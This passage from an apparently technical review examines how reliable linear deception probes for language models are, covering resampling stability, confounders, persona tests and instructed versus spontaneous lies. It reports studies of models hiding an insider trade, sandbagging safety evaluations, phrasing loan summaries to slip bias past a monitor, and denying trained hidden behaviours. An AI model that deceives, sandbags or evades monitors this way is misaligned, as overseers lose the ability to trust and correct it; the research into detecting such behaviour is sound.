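5. Score the same held-out answers with every refit. Compare the rankings, and count how many answers cross the threshold from one refit to another.
6. After a few hundred rounds, report the spread of the cosines, the rankings and the AUROC, including the worst cases.

With few lies, the separate draws in step 2 are essential. Suppose a dataset of $n$ independent answers contains three lies. The chance that an ordinary bootstrap sample contains none of them is

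$$\left(1-\frac{3}{n}\right)^n \approx e^{-3} \approx 0.05$$

When a dataset contains only three lies, about one resample in 20 has none, so a probe can't learn to separate lies from honest answers. Another 15% of resamples contain only one lie, drawn once. Drawing exactly three lies each time solves this, but there are only ten possible combinations, and in one round in nine all three draws are the same lie. The spread across refits therefore reflects those three lies and provides very little information about other lies.

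When lies are rare, a rank correlation over all held-out answers can also mislead, because most of those answers are honest. Two refits may rank thousands of honest answers almost identically and still disagree about which answers belong in the top 1%, the ones the probe flags. It is better to compare the top of the ranking separately.

The cosine has a problem too, which the perpendicular probes above illustrate. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, weights it by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the activations:

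$$\cos_\Sigma(w_1,w_2)=\frac{w_1^\top\Sigma w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^\top\Sigma w_1}\sqrt{w_2^\top\Sigma w_2}}$$

The weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the data used to compute $\Sigma$. For the perpendicular probes, the ordinary cosine is 0 and the weighted cosine is 1. Reporting both shows whether an unstable direction affects the scores.

### What counts as a high cosine

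Bootstrap samples reuse the same examples, which makes directions look more stable than they are. The simplest direction is the average activation for lies minus the average for honest answers. If the two classes don't really differ, this direction is pure noise. Yet in a space with thousands of dimensions, a bootstrap refit would still have a cosine of about 0.71 with the original direction, and two refits would have a cosine of about 0.5 with each other.

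By that standard, the early-layer cosines of 0.74 to 0.80 in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* would be barely above the noise level if the directions were differences of means. A fitted probe will have a different noise level, which a team can estimate by shuffling the labels and repeating the whole procedure.

Fitting on two halves of the data that share no examples avoids this problem, at the cost of using half as much data for each fit. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, did this for sentiment. For each language they had 100 pairs of messages, one pleased and one annoyed, on 25 topics. They used ten topics to choose a layer, then repeatedly split the other 15 into groups of seven and eight and compared the directions from the two groups. Among the models was Gemma 4 12B,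 for which they found these average cosines:

| Language | Difference of means | Logistic regression weights | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.81 | 0.40 | 99.2% |
| Hausa | 0.61 | 0.15 | 80.8% |
| Yoruba | 0.22 | 0.12 | 62.5% |

The accuracy figures come from probes trained on the ten other topics, not from the fits used to calculate the cosines. Even so, the English row shows that near-perfect classification is possible at a layer where two samples give quite different probe weights. Differences of means agreed better between samples than probe weights did in all 23 usable combinations of model, language and method of reading the activations. The comparison somewhat favors differences of means, because the researchers had chosen the layers where these were most stable.

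Agreement usually improves with more data. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) measured how fast. A steering vector is a direction, often computed as a difference of means, that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior. Braun computed one from 500 pairs of answers for each of 36 behaviors in Llama 2 7B, then recomputed it from random subsets, 25 times per subset size. For most behaviors, the average cosine similarity with the 500-pair vector was above 0.9 at 100 pairs and above 0.95 at 150.

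These figures are flattering because each subset was part of the 500 pairs. If $V$ is the variance of the pair differences relative to the squared length of their true mean, the expected cosine for $n$ pairs out of $N$ is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+V/N}{1+V/n}}$$

whereas two separate samples of $n$ pairs would have a cosine of about $1/(1+V/n)$. A cosine of 0.9 at 100 out of 500 pairs implies that $V$ is about 31, so two separate samples of 100 would agree at only about 0.76. That is still far from chance, but the angle between them is about 40 degrees.

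Braun also varied the prompts, and some types put an explicit instruction to show or avoid the behavior before every question. When no answer was prefilled, these prompts gave cosines above 0.95 from only ten pairs for most behaviors, probably because every pair contained the same contrast between instructions and the average quickly settled on whatever those instructions change in the model. These vectors were no better at steering than the others. Many deception probes are also trained on contrasting instructions, and their directions could be stable for the same reason.

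### What changes a deception probe

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* measured which choices affect a deception probe's accuracy most. Its probes learned from pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, like the direction in the Moon-landing experiment. The researchers fitted 2,000 of them to Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens from which they took activations. They then used an analysis of variance, which divides the variation in AUROC among the factors that go with it:

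| Factor | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Choice of tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

For Gemma, 23.6% remained unexplained. The researchers conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than the content of the statements. Another, more modest explanation is that the labels come from the instructions, so a probe trained on "tell a white lie" learns a different distinction from one trained on "make up fake sources". Resampling within one instruction pair would not reveal how much the choice of instructions matters.

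The shares also depend on the options compared. The study tried only three layers of Gemma, none from roughly the first half of the model, and a wider range could have given layer a larger share. The 2.5% suggests that the subject of the facts hardly matters, but it comes from replacing one set of about 200 facts with another. It doesn't measure how much a probe with only three lies as positive examples would change if it had three different ones.

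Different instructions can still produce probes with similar scores. Probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies formed a cluster whose scores had an average correlation of 0.85. In another cluster, which included bluffing and overt lies, the average correlation was 0.53.

The choice among already trained probes is less stable. The researchers split each of ten test datasets in half, picked the best of 16 probes on one half and checked its rank on the other. It ranked first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6% expected by chance. The average rank correlation between halves was 0.69, but it was 0.20 on a dataset where the probes did poorly. The choice of probe should therefore be repeated for each resample.

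In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) refitted deception probes on different samples of their training data. The data contain 163,016 conversations from 28 families, labelled by whether the model states something it believes to be false. The researchers trained 640 probes on subsets of these conversations and tested them on AI agents, some of which had a hidden harmful task. With 3,000 training examples, the results varied so widely that the researchers couldn't tell whether more families helped. The results varied most for a small transformer probe, in runs that used all 28 families and differed only in which examples they drew. With 39,000 examples, going from 14 families to 28 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005.

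With 39,000 examples, accuracy can change very little when the mix of training data changes, but having only three known lies is a very different situation. The comparison also covers only AUROC, so the probes could have scored similarly while flagging different actions.

### When a stable score is enough

If hundreds of refits give nearly the same direction and AUROC, the result probably doesn't depend on a few unusual training examples. But the interval reflects only what the resampling varied, so it won't reveal a confounder present in every sample. Said and colleagues found that Yoruba "sentiment" directions at one layer of AfroLlama, a model for African languages, had a cosine of 0.94 across samples, yet the direction was almost identical to one for sentence length, with an absolute cosine of 0.997. Similarly, when Elabid and colleagues refitted their chemistry probes on 100 bootstrap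 samples, the median cosines were close to 1 for nearly all properties with or without a correction for string length, so stability did not distinguish the corrected probes from the uncorrected ones.

A team that only wants to rank answers for review can accept an unstable direction if the refits agree on which answers to flag. The refits may stop agreeing in a new situation, as the perpendicular probes did at $(1, -1)$. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) found that a probe could transfer poorly to new kinds of deception even though another direction in the same activations separated them well.

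To claim that a direction *is* the model's representation of deception, researchers should at least show that the direction and the effects of changing it reappear in new samples. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) compared two ways of extracting steering vectors for traits such as truthfulness. The cosine similarity between the two methods' vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their measured effects on the text were similar. This is partly because some changes to activations don't affect the output, so many vectors can have the same effect. But the effects would also look similar if both vectors barely steered the model, and comparing the vectors only with each other can't rule this out.

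Knowing that a direction affects a model's answers doesn't tell us which features cause the effect. Tiwari and colleagues removed a truth direction, fitted by a method with no regularization setting, from Gemma's activations, which flipped 18% of its true-or-false answers. Removing the 16 SAE features most aligned with the direction flipped only about 6%. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both alignment and the output's sensitivity to them flipped 12%, and removing random features flipped about 1%. A similar ordering held over five seeds and resamples, so this is one causal finding that survived refitting. It doesn't offer a way to make the model honest, though. In one test of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips went from "true" to "false", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

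A team that uses a deception probe for monitoring can check whether its scores are stable without knowing which answers are lies. The team can run several refitted probes on recent answers from actual use and compare which answers they flag. If the flags differ, the answers that get reviewed depend on which training sample was used.

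## Do deception probes survive changes of wording, persona and task?

Refitting a probe on new samples can't show whether it works on lies told in another style or for another reason. The best-known evidence that probes can handle such changes comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who in 2025 trained linear probes on very simple data and tested them on more elaborate deception by Llama 3.3 70B.

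One of their training sets paired true scientific statements with an instruction to be honest or dishonest. This set also produced the direction that failed on the Moon landing. They left the last five tokens of each statement out of the probe's training data, which might include "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the sentence true, so the probe had to learn from the effect of the instruction. Another set contained short role-play stories in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive. The smallest was a single question, "Are you being deceptive?", answered once with yes and once with no.

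The tests included a simulated trader that hides an insider trade from its managers, and a model that deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). The probe's AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set so that it flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in the tests.

These are strong results for a probe whose training data included no trades or safety evaluations. But the 1% refers to chats unrelated to deception, which are easy to classify as honest. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* describes later work in which probes of this type often flagged harmless fiction and role-play.

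### Other reasons to lie

Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) built Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from four open-weight models, to test detectors on a wider range of lies. They count a response as a lie if the model states something it believes to be false. They check what a model believes by asking it the same question several times without pressure to lie.

Detectors that worked on some types of lie failed on others, as Anthropic notes in its work on lie detection. The types differ in motive and subject. In "instructed deception", the system prompt tells the model to deceive the user about a simple fact. In the "harm-pressure" sets, the model denies knowing an answer or picks a different one, for example because the user has said they want to do harm. In the "convincing game", the model claims the opposite of how it normally describes itself.

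*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) tested small neural-network probes trained only on instructed deception. With the most data and the fullest access to activations, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.99 on new statements of the same type and 0.67 on other types. When the model lied by choosing a different answer under harm pressure, the probes did no better than chance on either Llama or Mistral.

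As the number of training conversations grew from about 560 to 3,000, the probes kept improving on instructed deception but got slightly worse on the other types. Probes that used only a summary of the word probabilities showed no comparable decline. The researchers suspect that extra data tunes a probe more closely to traces of the instruction to lie. If so, collecting more instructed lies will make estimates of a probe's performance on those lies more precise, but will make the probe worse at detecting other types of deception.

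EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, had similar trouble in a July 2026 contest in which 19 teams built lie detectors for models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. Its probes often did well on the development data but dropped to chance on the leaderboard. The group later tested five of them on 28 varied deception datasets. Each did very well on some datasets and significantly worse than chance on at least one. However, at the usual 5% significance level, a probe performing at chance on all 28 would have about a 50% probability of scoring significantly below chance on at least one. The evidence that the probes fail to transfer is therefore stronger than the evidence that they do worse than chance on some datasets.

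Detectors that read only the conversation nearly matched those that could also read activations. EleutherAI's best conversation-only entry reached an AUROC of 0.926, and its best entry with access to activations reached 0.945. The latter used a linear probe only when the model had used tools and the conversation contained no claim that another model could check. The small gap probably depends on the kind of lie, since many of the contest's lies were about checkable facts.

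Such detectors can also succeed for the wrong reason. In one experiment, the suspect model gave the same "don't know" reply to 120 trivia questions, half of which it could answer. Judge models still distinguished the lies from the honest replies with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. They seem to have inferred which questions the suspect could answer from which ones they could answer themselves.

### Fifteen characters who deny the facts

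The Moon-landing question comes from a larger stress test by Von Klinski and colleagues, who put 1,486 questions to Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, with and without a character to play, and collected 8,916 responses. The 15 characters include real-life types such as a flat-earther or an astrologer, fictional ones such as a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*, and historical ones such as a medieval physician. The first author checked that the assistant's answers were true and that the characters' answers contradicted them.

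The researchers call a false answer a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an assistant, even if it suits the character it is playing. It makes sense to want a detector that catches such answers, because a user who believes one is just as misinformed, even though many people wouldn't call an actor's lines lies.

They tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions, in both setups of the Moon-landing experiment: with each answer after its own prompt, and with both after the character's prompt (the shared-persona test). Three further tests each reversed the usual relationship between truth and one possible confounder:

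- Likelihood. Models usually find true answers more probable. In the persona data, the assistant's answer was the more probable one in 83% of pairs. The test is a long quiz in which false answers earn points, so that by the last round the model gives the false answer almost all of the probability.
- Persona belief. The model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt says that the reply may agree or disagree with her.
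- Compliance. The prompt asks for 7 + 6 and demands a number in square brackets. The true answer is "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the false one is "[11]", which follows it.

The table gives the AUROCs for Llama.

| What the probe learned from | Own prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest or dishonest instruction (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
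| Role-play stories (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| Honest or untruthful instruction | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| True and false statements, in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
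| Follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Repaired probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Under the shared persona, the score of the probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328, a larger drop than the first probe's. Another probe's score hardly changed. It had been trained on true and false answers to the same prompts, so it could not have learned to tell them apart by the prompt.

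The shared-persona test moves the assistant's answers out of the context in which the model wrote them, which might by itself worsen a probe's performance. Von Klinski and colleagues checked this by placing both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt instead. The earlier probes and the repaired one then had an average AUROC of 0.798, about the same as with the original prompts and higher than the 0.676 under the shared persona. Moving the answers is therefore not enough to explain the failures.

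On Llama, all but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on compliance. The exception, the "Are you being deceptive?" probe, ranked answers backwards in the original persona test. Reversing its scores to correct this would lower its compliance result to 0.044, similar to the others. Likelihood alone can't explain the pattern, because two of the probes that failed on compliance scored 1.000 on the likelihood test. The pattern is weaker on the Gemma models, where several probes scored above chance on compliance and a few were nearly perfect.

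The repaired probe is trained on the true and false statements in a chat, plus questions with a forced answer. For example, the system prompt is an instruction to answer "No" to every question, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers insert both "Yes" and "No" as replies and label "Yes" as honest. The honest answer in these examples disobeys the system prompt and is improbable, so a probe that relies on obedience or probability gets them wrong.

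As the researchers say, the perfect scores on the three confounder tests are unsurprising, because they designed the training data to remove those confounders. The 0.976 on the shared persona is better evidence, since the training data contained no characters. Without the forced answers, that score was 0.885. A larger improvement over the plain-text version came from reading the activations at the marker that ends the model's turn instead of at the last word of the statement, which raised the shared-persona AUROC from 0.607 to 0.898. But the compliance score stayed far below chance until the researchers added the forced answers.

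The repaired probe's average score never fell below 0.900 on any of the three models, although it scored only 0.693 for a British wizard persona on Gemma 3. Von Klinski and colleagues warn that confounders they haven't identified could still make it fail, and they have evidence that such confounders exist. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three confounder tests but only 0.171 under the shared persona.

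### When two labels never disagree

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, reduces the compliance problem to a game with a secret number, either 0 or 1. The system prompt tells the model the number, and someone then asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and tell a rival the opposite. This gives four cases:

| | Secret number is 0 | Secret number is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| An ally asks | True: 0. Called for: 0 | True: 1. Called for: 1 |
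| A rival asks | True: 0. Called for: 1 | True: 1. Called for: 0 |

Suppose a team trains a truth probe only on the top row, where the model tells the truth as it should. The true number and the answer the task calls for are then the same on every example, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. Fitting a probe to either one is the same calculation and gives the same weights.

Resampling can't separate the two readings, because the labels are also identical in every bootstrap sample of the top row.

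In the bottom row, the two readings make opposite predictions. Switching all the labels turns every correctly ordered pair of examples into a wrongly ordered one, so for the same scores on rivals

$$\text{AUROC for the truth} + \text{AUROC for the called-for answer} = 1$$

Jayabahu rewarded Gemma 2 9B for playing the game until it lied to the rival every time. A probe trained on allies then had an AUROC for the truth of 0.006 at the final layer, averaged over three training runs. This means that the probe ranked the answer the game called for almost perfectly, at 0.994, so the low score does not prove that the model had learned to hide the truth from the probe. A probe trained on allies and rivals together scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth could still be decoded from them.

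Aliasing means that the training data don't determine which label a probe follows, so the probe may still follow the right one. In two other models, which learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the number, the probes trained on allies had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth. In another experiment, with Llama 3.1 8B, two probes classified held-out allies perfectly, but on the same rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

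The remedy is to include cases where the labels differ, but the evidence for this is limited. The probe trained on both rows had about twice as many examples, and the number appeared in the prompt, so the probe may have read a copy of it. Jayabahu tested for copying by having Gemma work out the number from a comparison of two quantities. The mixed probe was then at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in later layers, which is hard to explain by copying. However, Gemma lied to rivals only part of the time in that version.

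The approach in the bottom row also requires labelled lies, which a team may not have if it has never caught its model lying. The forced answers in the repaired probe avoid this problem because researchers can write both replies themselves. However, the probe then learns from sentences inserted into the model's turn, and their activations may differ from those of a lie the model produces on its own.

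### Narrow data, wrong directions or different kinds of lie

Aliasing explains how a probe can fail when two labels coincide in training, but not how hard it is to train one that works on a new kind of lie. The training data may be too narrow, in which case more varied data should help, even with variations the probe has never seen.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested deception probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean data, but their performance collapsed when the style of the text changed. Kumar then added some styles to the probes' training data for two of the models, and the average AUROCs on other styles were 0.979 and 0.983. This is good evidence that narrow training data caused those failures, but adding styles may not help when a model has a new reason to lie. Kumar's probes also transferred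 poorly between domains of deception, and differences in which layer they read did not explain this. Hollinsworth and colleagues also gained almost nothing from adding more families of training data once they had enough examples.

It is also possible that even narrow data contain a direction that would transfer, but ordinary fitting misses it. If so, restricting the probe to the right part of the activations should help, even without new examples. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* tried this with principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. The researchers trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B on role-play and tested them on insider trading and sandbagging. They fitted the weights to the role-play data but chose the components by results on the new task, each time adding the one that improved the result most, and stopped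 after about 15.

This procedure needs labelled examples of the new task, so it shows only that a suitable direction exists. The researchers also asked a language model to read the role-play examples that scored highest and lowest on each component and judge whether the contrast would carry over to other settings. The model picked 19 components without seeing the new tasks.

| Test | All directions | 19 picked by the judge | Picked with labels from the new task |
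|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on an insider trade | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The judge closed 78% of the gap on the insider trade and 25% on sandbagging. Kumar also found that the signal was spread across several dimensions. One-dimensional probes reached only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes with five or more dimensions recovered the signal. This is weaker evidence against a single "deception direction" than it seems, because a linear probe on five components still combines them into one direction.

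The model may also represent different kinds of deception differently. If so, a probe made for one kind should beat a general probe on that kind, and no single linear probe should do well on all of them. On ten datasets from Gemma 2 9B, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* reports an average AUROC of 0.689 for a probe using the instruction pair of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 0.721 for the best single probe, and 0.797 for the best specialized probe for each dataset. The largest gain was on lies about known facts under pressure, where a probe trained on dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697.

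However, the researchers picked the specialized probes after seeing how they did on each dataset. With 23 specialized instruction pairs to choose from, some of the selected probes will have scored best partly by chance, so 0.797 overestimates what a team would get if it had to choose in advance. In synthetic tests where the type of deception was known beforehand, probes matched to that type still often beat the general one.

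Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, offer evidence that general and specialized truth directions coexist. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one kind of truth, such as facts, logic or ethics, worked well on the others. But they were close to chance, at about 0.55, on sycophantic lies, where the model drops its own answer to agree with the user. A single linear probe trained on all the kinds together did about as well on each as the best specialized probe, which is evidence that a common direction exists. After removing the most general directions, the researchers still found others that worked in one domain and hardly at all elsewhere.

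They also found that the covariance-weighted cosine between two probes predicted almost exactly how well one would do on the other's data, with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. This is partly arithmetic, because a high weighted cosine means that the two probes' scores agree, and a probe that agrees with a nearly perfect one has to do well. The weighted cosine therefore predicts which probes will transfer but doesn't explain why. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that truth directions also change with the layer, the type of task and simple instructions about judging correctness, so even a "general" direction may hold only for the settings tried.

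Some probes may fail because studies define lying differently. Ying and colleagues tell the model to pretend to be dishonest and then count a true statement as the lie, because the user expects a false one. Von Klinski and colleagues label answers by whether they are factually true, whatever the prompt asks for. A probe that passes one of these tests will probably do badly on the other. EleutherAI points to a response that Liars' Bench counts as a lie even though it announces a deceptive answer before placing Ankara in Luxembourg, and so is unlikely to fool anyone.

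The evidence that probes fail because their training data are too narrow is strongest for changes of wording. It is less clear for new reasons to lie, because the training data for Ying and colleagues' general probe included sycophantic lies. A stricter test would train a probe on every kind of deception except one and check whether it detects the missing kind. If narrow data are the problem, the probe should succeed once the other kinds are varied enough, but if the model represents each kind differently, the probe should keep failing however many other kinds are added.

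## Do instructed lies stand in for rare, spontaneous ones?

In most of the experiments described so far, a model lied because researchers had told it to, given it a character to play or put it under pressure. Safety researchers worry most about lies that nobody requested, which are rare. To test whether a detector trained on requested lies also catches unrequested ones, researchers need reliably labeled examples of both, which Smith and colleagues argue they don't have.

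### What the label "deceptive" claims

A false statement can be a mistake. Researchers can call it a lie only if they have evidence that the model believes otherwise, and strategic deception only if they also have evidence that the model intended to mislead. Beliefs and intentions are internal, and different ones can produce the same text.

Smith and colleagues adapt a scale from research on animals to separate the cases. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape. An opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens the door, without any idea of what its owner thinks. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe, and only this case is strategic. One way to tell the dog from the poker player is to change what the target believes. If the dog keeps whining when its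 owner obviously no longer believes it, the dog is probably following a habit.

The same doubt arises with a model that Farquhar and colleagues trained to assess loan applications. It summarizes each application, and another copy of the model makes the decision from the summary. The training rewarded the model for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavored applicants in more critical language, which got the bias past the monitor. It may have planned to hide the applicants' nationality, or it may have acquired a reflex to write harshly about some of them because doing so was rewarded. Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely, given how narrow the training was, but say that confirming this would take further investigation. One could tell the model that no monitor will read the summary and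 see whether it starts to mention nationality. Until the question is settled, a low score from a deception probe on these summaries could mean either that the probe missed deception or that there was none to detect.

Prompts can also change what a model treats as true. A model that contradicts its usual answer while playing a character may be sincere within the role, in which case it is not lying.

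### Dropping intention, or verifying belief

One reply is to give up on intention. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth and colleagues of the research group FAR.AI look for "knowing falsehoods", meaning statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose. They accept any of three kinds of evidence for a belief:

- The conversation itself contains the fact, for example in the output of a tool.
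- The model gives a different answer when researchers remove the pressure to lie and change as little else as possible.
- The model could not have done well in training without learning the fact.

They call a falsehood contextual when the conversation alone reveals it. Because one labelled transcript works for every model, they could collect 163,016 such examples. Recognizing other falsehoods, which they call introspective, requires knowledge of the particular model. If a model denies having a hidden goal, for instance, the transcript doesn't show whether it has one.

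This narrower target excludes deception through true statements. If the loan model's harsh summaries contain nothing false, a perfect detector of knowing falsehoods should not flag them, even if they mislead the monitor.

Another reply is to keep only the cases with good evidence of what the model believes. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried this at the UK's AI Security Institute with model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known unwanted trait. They acknowledge that the approach is circular, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore build tests only from lies they can detect in some other way, and these tests probably leave out the lies that are hardest to detect.

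Most published organisms don't meet even this standard. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families and found little evidence that the models hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. One earlier model was trained to treat every user as female and to deny knowing the user's gender, but on new tasks where gender mattered, it assumed a male user 23% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B, the most common starting point for such organisms, also reports unreliably on its own behavior. Without any training to invent citations, it reported doing so on 8 of 40 questions, while two Qwen models did on only one each.

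They also checked the labels of the harm-pressure questions in Liars' Bench on which a model chooses a different answer. Their automated check disputed 13% of the "honest" labels and 34% of the "lie" labels for Llama 3.3 70B. Suppose a share $a$ of the lies and a share $b$ of the honest answers have the wrong label, and these errors are unrelated to a detector's scores. A detector with a true AUROC of $A$ will then appear to have

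$$A_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (1 - a - b)(A - 0.5)$$

If every disputed label were wrong, a perfect detector would score only 0.77. But such errors can't explain why the probes in an earlier study scored at chance on these questions, because any detector that beats chance with correct labels would still beat it with these errors.

### Lies without a request

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) compared prompted and unprompted lies in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. They were studying a training method in which a linear probe flags suspicious answers for an expensive, reliable rater to check. To collect lies in the model's own words, they used prompts that induce deception and had a judge model verify the responses. Only 271 of 2,979 deceptive responses from an 8-billion-parameter model were unprompted, as were 122 of 2,928 from a 70-billion-parameter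 model. The AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.72 on unprompted lies and between 0.90 and 1.00 on prompted ones.

Small samples don't explain this gap. An AUROC of 0.72 measured on 122 independent lies has a standard error of about 0.03, even with only 122 honest answers. Wrong labels would explain it only if about half of the supposed unprompted lies were honest answers, which by the formula above would lower an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.72.

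Testing on both kinds of lies together would have hidden poor detection of unprompted ones, because they made up only 4% of the larger model's lies. A probe with an AUROC of 0.99 on prompted lies and 0.60 on unprompted ones would score 0.97 overall.

In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) found much better transfer in Llama 3.1 70B. Every prompt described a scenario, gave the model a fact and included a question about it. The instructed version also included an instruction to be honest or to deceive. The spontaneous version included only an incentive to deceive, and a judge model labeled which answers were deceptive. These lies are spontaneous in that no one instructed the model to lie, although the scenarios were written to elicit deception.

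| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.918 |

The last figure is the best result from several choices of tokens, so it slightly overstates performance. The instructed probes also failed at classifying the type of deception. They correctly classified 99.5% of the honest spontaneous answers but only 16% of the fabrications and 39% of the omissions.

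Luikham offers two explanations for why probes transfer better from spontaneous lies to instructed ones than the reverse. Spontaneous lies may leave fainter traces, so a probe that can detect them can easily detect stronger ones. Or the judge's noisier labels may have kept the probe from relying on peculiarities of the setting. Another possible reason is that a probe trained on spontaneous lies could not use the instruction to lie as a shortcut.

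Instructed and spontaneous deception do seem to have something in common. The cosine similarity between their directions was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for unrelated directions. Although instructed lies gave the worse detector, their direction was better at causing fabrication. Adding it to the model's activations raised the average fabrication score on spontaneous prompts from 6 to 85 out of 100, while adding the direction from spontaneous lies raised it only to 46.

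It isn't clear why this study found an AUROC of 0.92 when the other found at most 0.72. Luikham's two sets of scenarios were built similarly, which probably helped, since a probe had to generalize less than it would between unrelated situations.

### Lies that training puts in

A model organism lies because of training that researchers designed, even though its prompt doesn't instruct it to. Its lies therefore fall somewhere between instructed and spontaneous ones.

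Cooney and colleagues began with prompted lies. They gave 31 open-weight models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, trivia questions that the models could answer, along with one of 64 prompts encouraging honesty or one of 64 encouraging lies. They then compared four detectors:

- A probe of the kind Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained on honest and dishonest instructions.
- A new probe that asks the model "did you lie?" and reads its activations at the yes or no.
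- A classifier that asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and uses the probabilities of the answers.
- A judge model that reads the conversation, including the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before answering.

All four tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. While rebuilding the first of these probes, the researchers found that the original code had set its threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole responses. Correcting this lowered the probe's recall on role-play from 96% to 73.2%. The correction does not affect the AUROCs that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported.

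For the trained lies, they made 13 model organisms from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. They wrote a system prompt describing a hidden behavior, such as inventing citations on AI safety or doing badly on mathematics in English. They collected the model's responses under that prompt, had another model edit them slightly, and trained the original model on the edited responses without the prompt. The organisms mention the behavior in their chain of thought but deny it in their answers.

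A model could learn to write such reasoning without the belief having any wider influence, so the researchers tested some organisms on unfamiliar tasks. For example, they asked the ones that assume a particular gender to translate sentences into French, where word endings can depend on the speaker's gender. Organisms based on the older Qwen model used the trained gender in 60% of cases, and those based on the newer one did so in 78%. Some of the remaining answers may have avoided indicating a gender. On 94% of new mathematics questions, the mathematics organisms reasoned about underperforming.

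Three of the detectors did much worse on these organisms than on prompted lies. Balanced accuracy in the table averages the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
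| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because it read the chain of thought, and the researchers had kept only lies whose chain of thought revealed what the model believed.

Part of the fall in balanced accuracy comes from the threshold, which the researchers set so that each detector flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses. At that threshold the instruction probe was nearly useless on the organisms, but its AUROC of 0.75 means it still scored a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer about 75% of the time.

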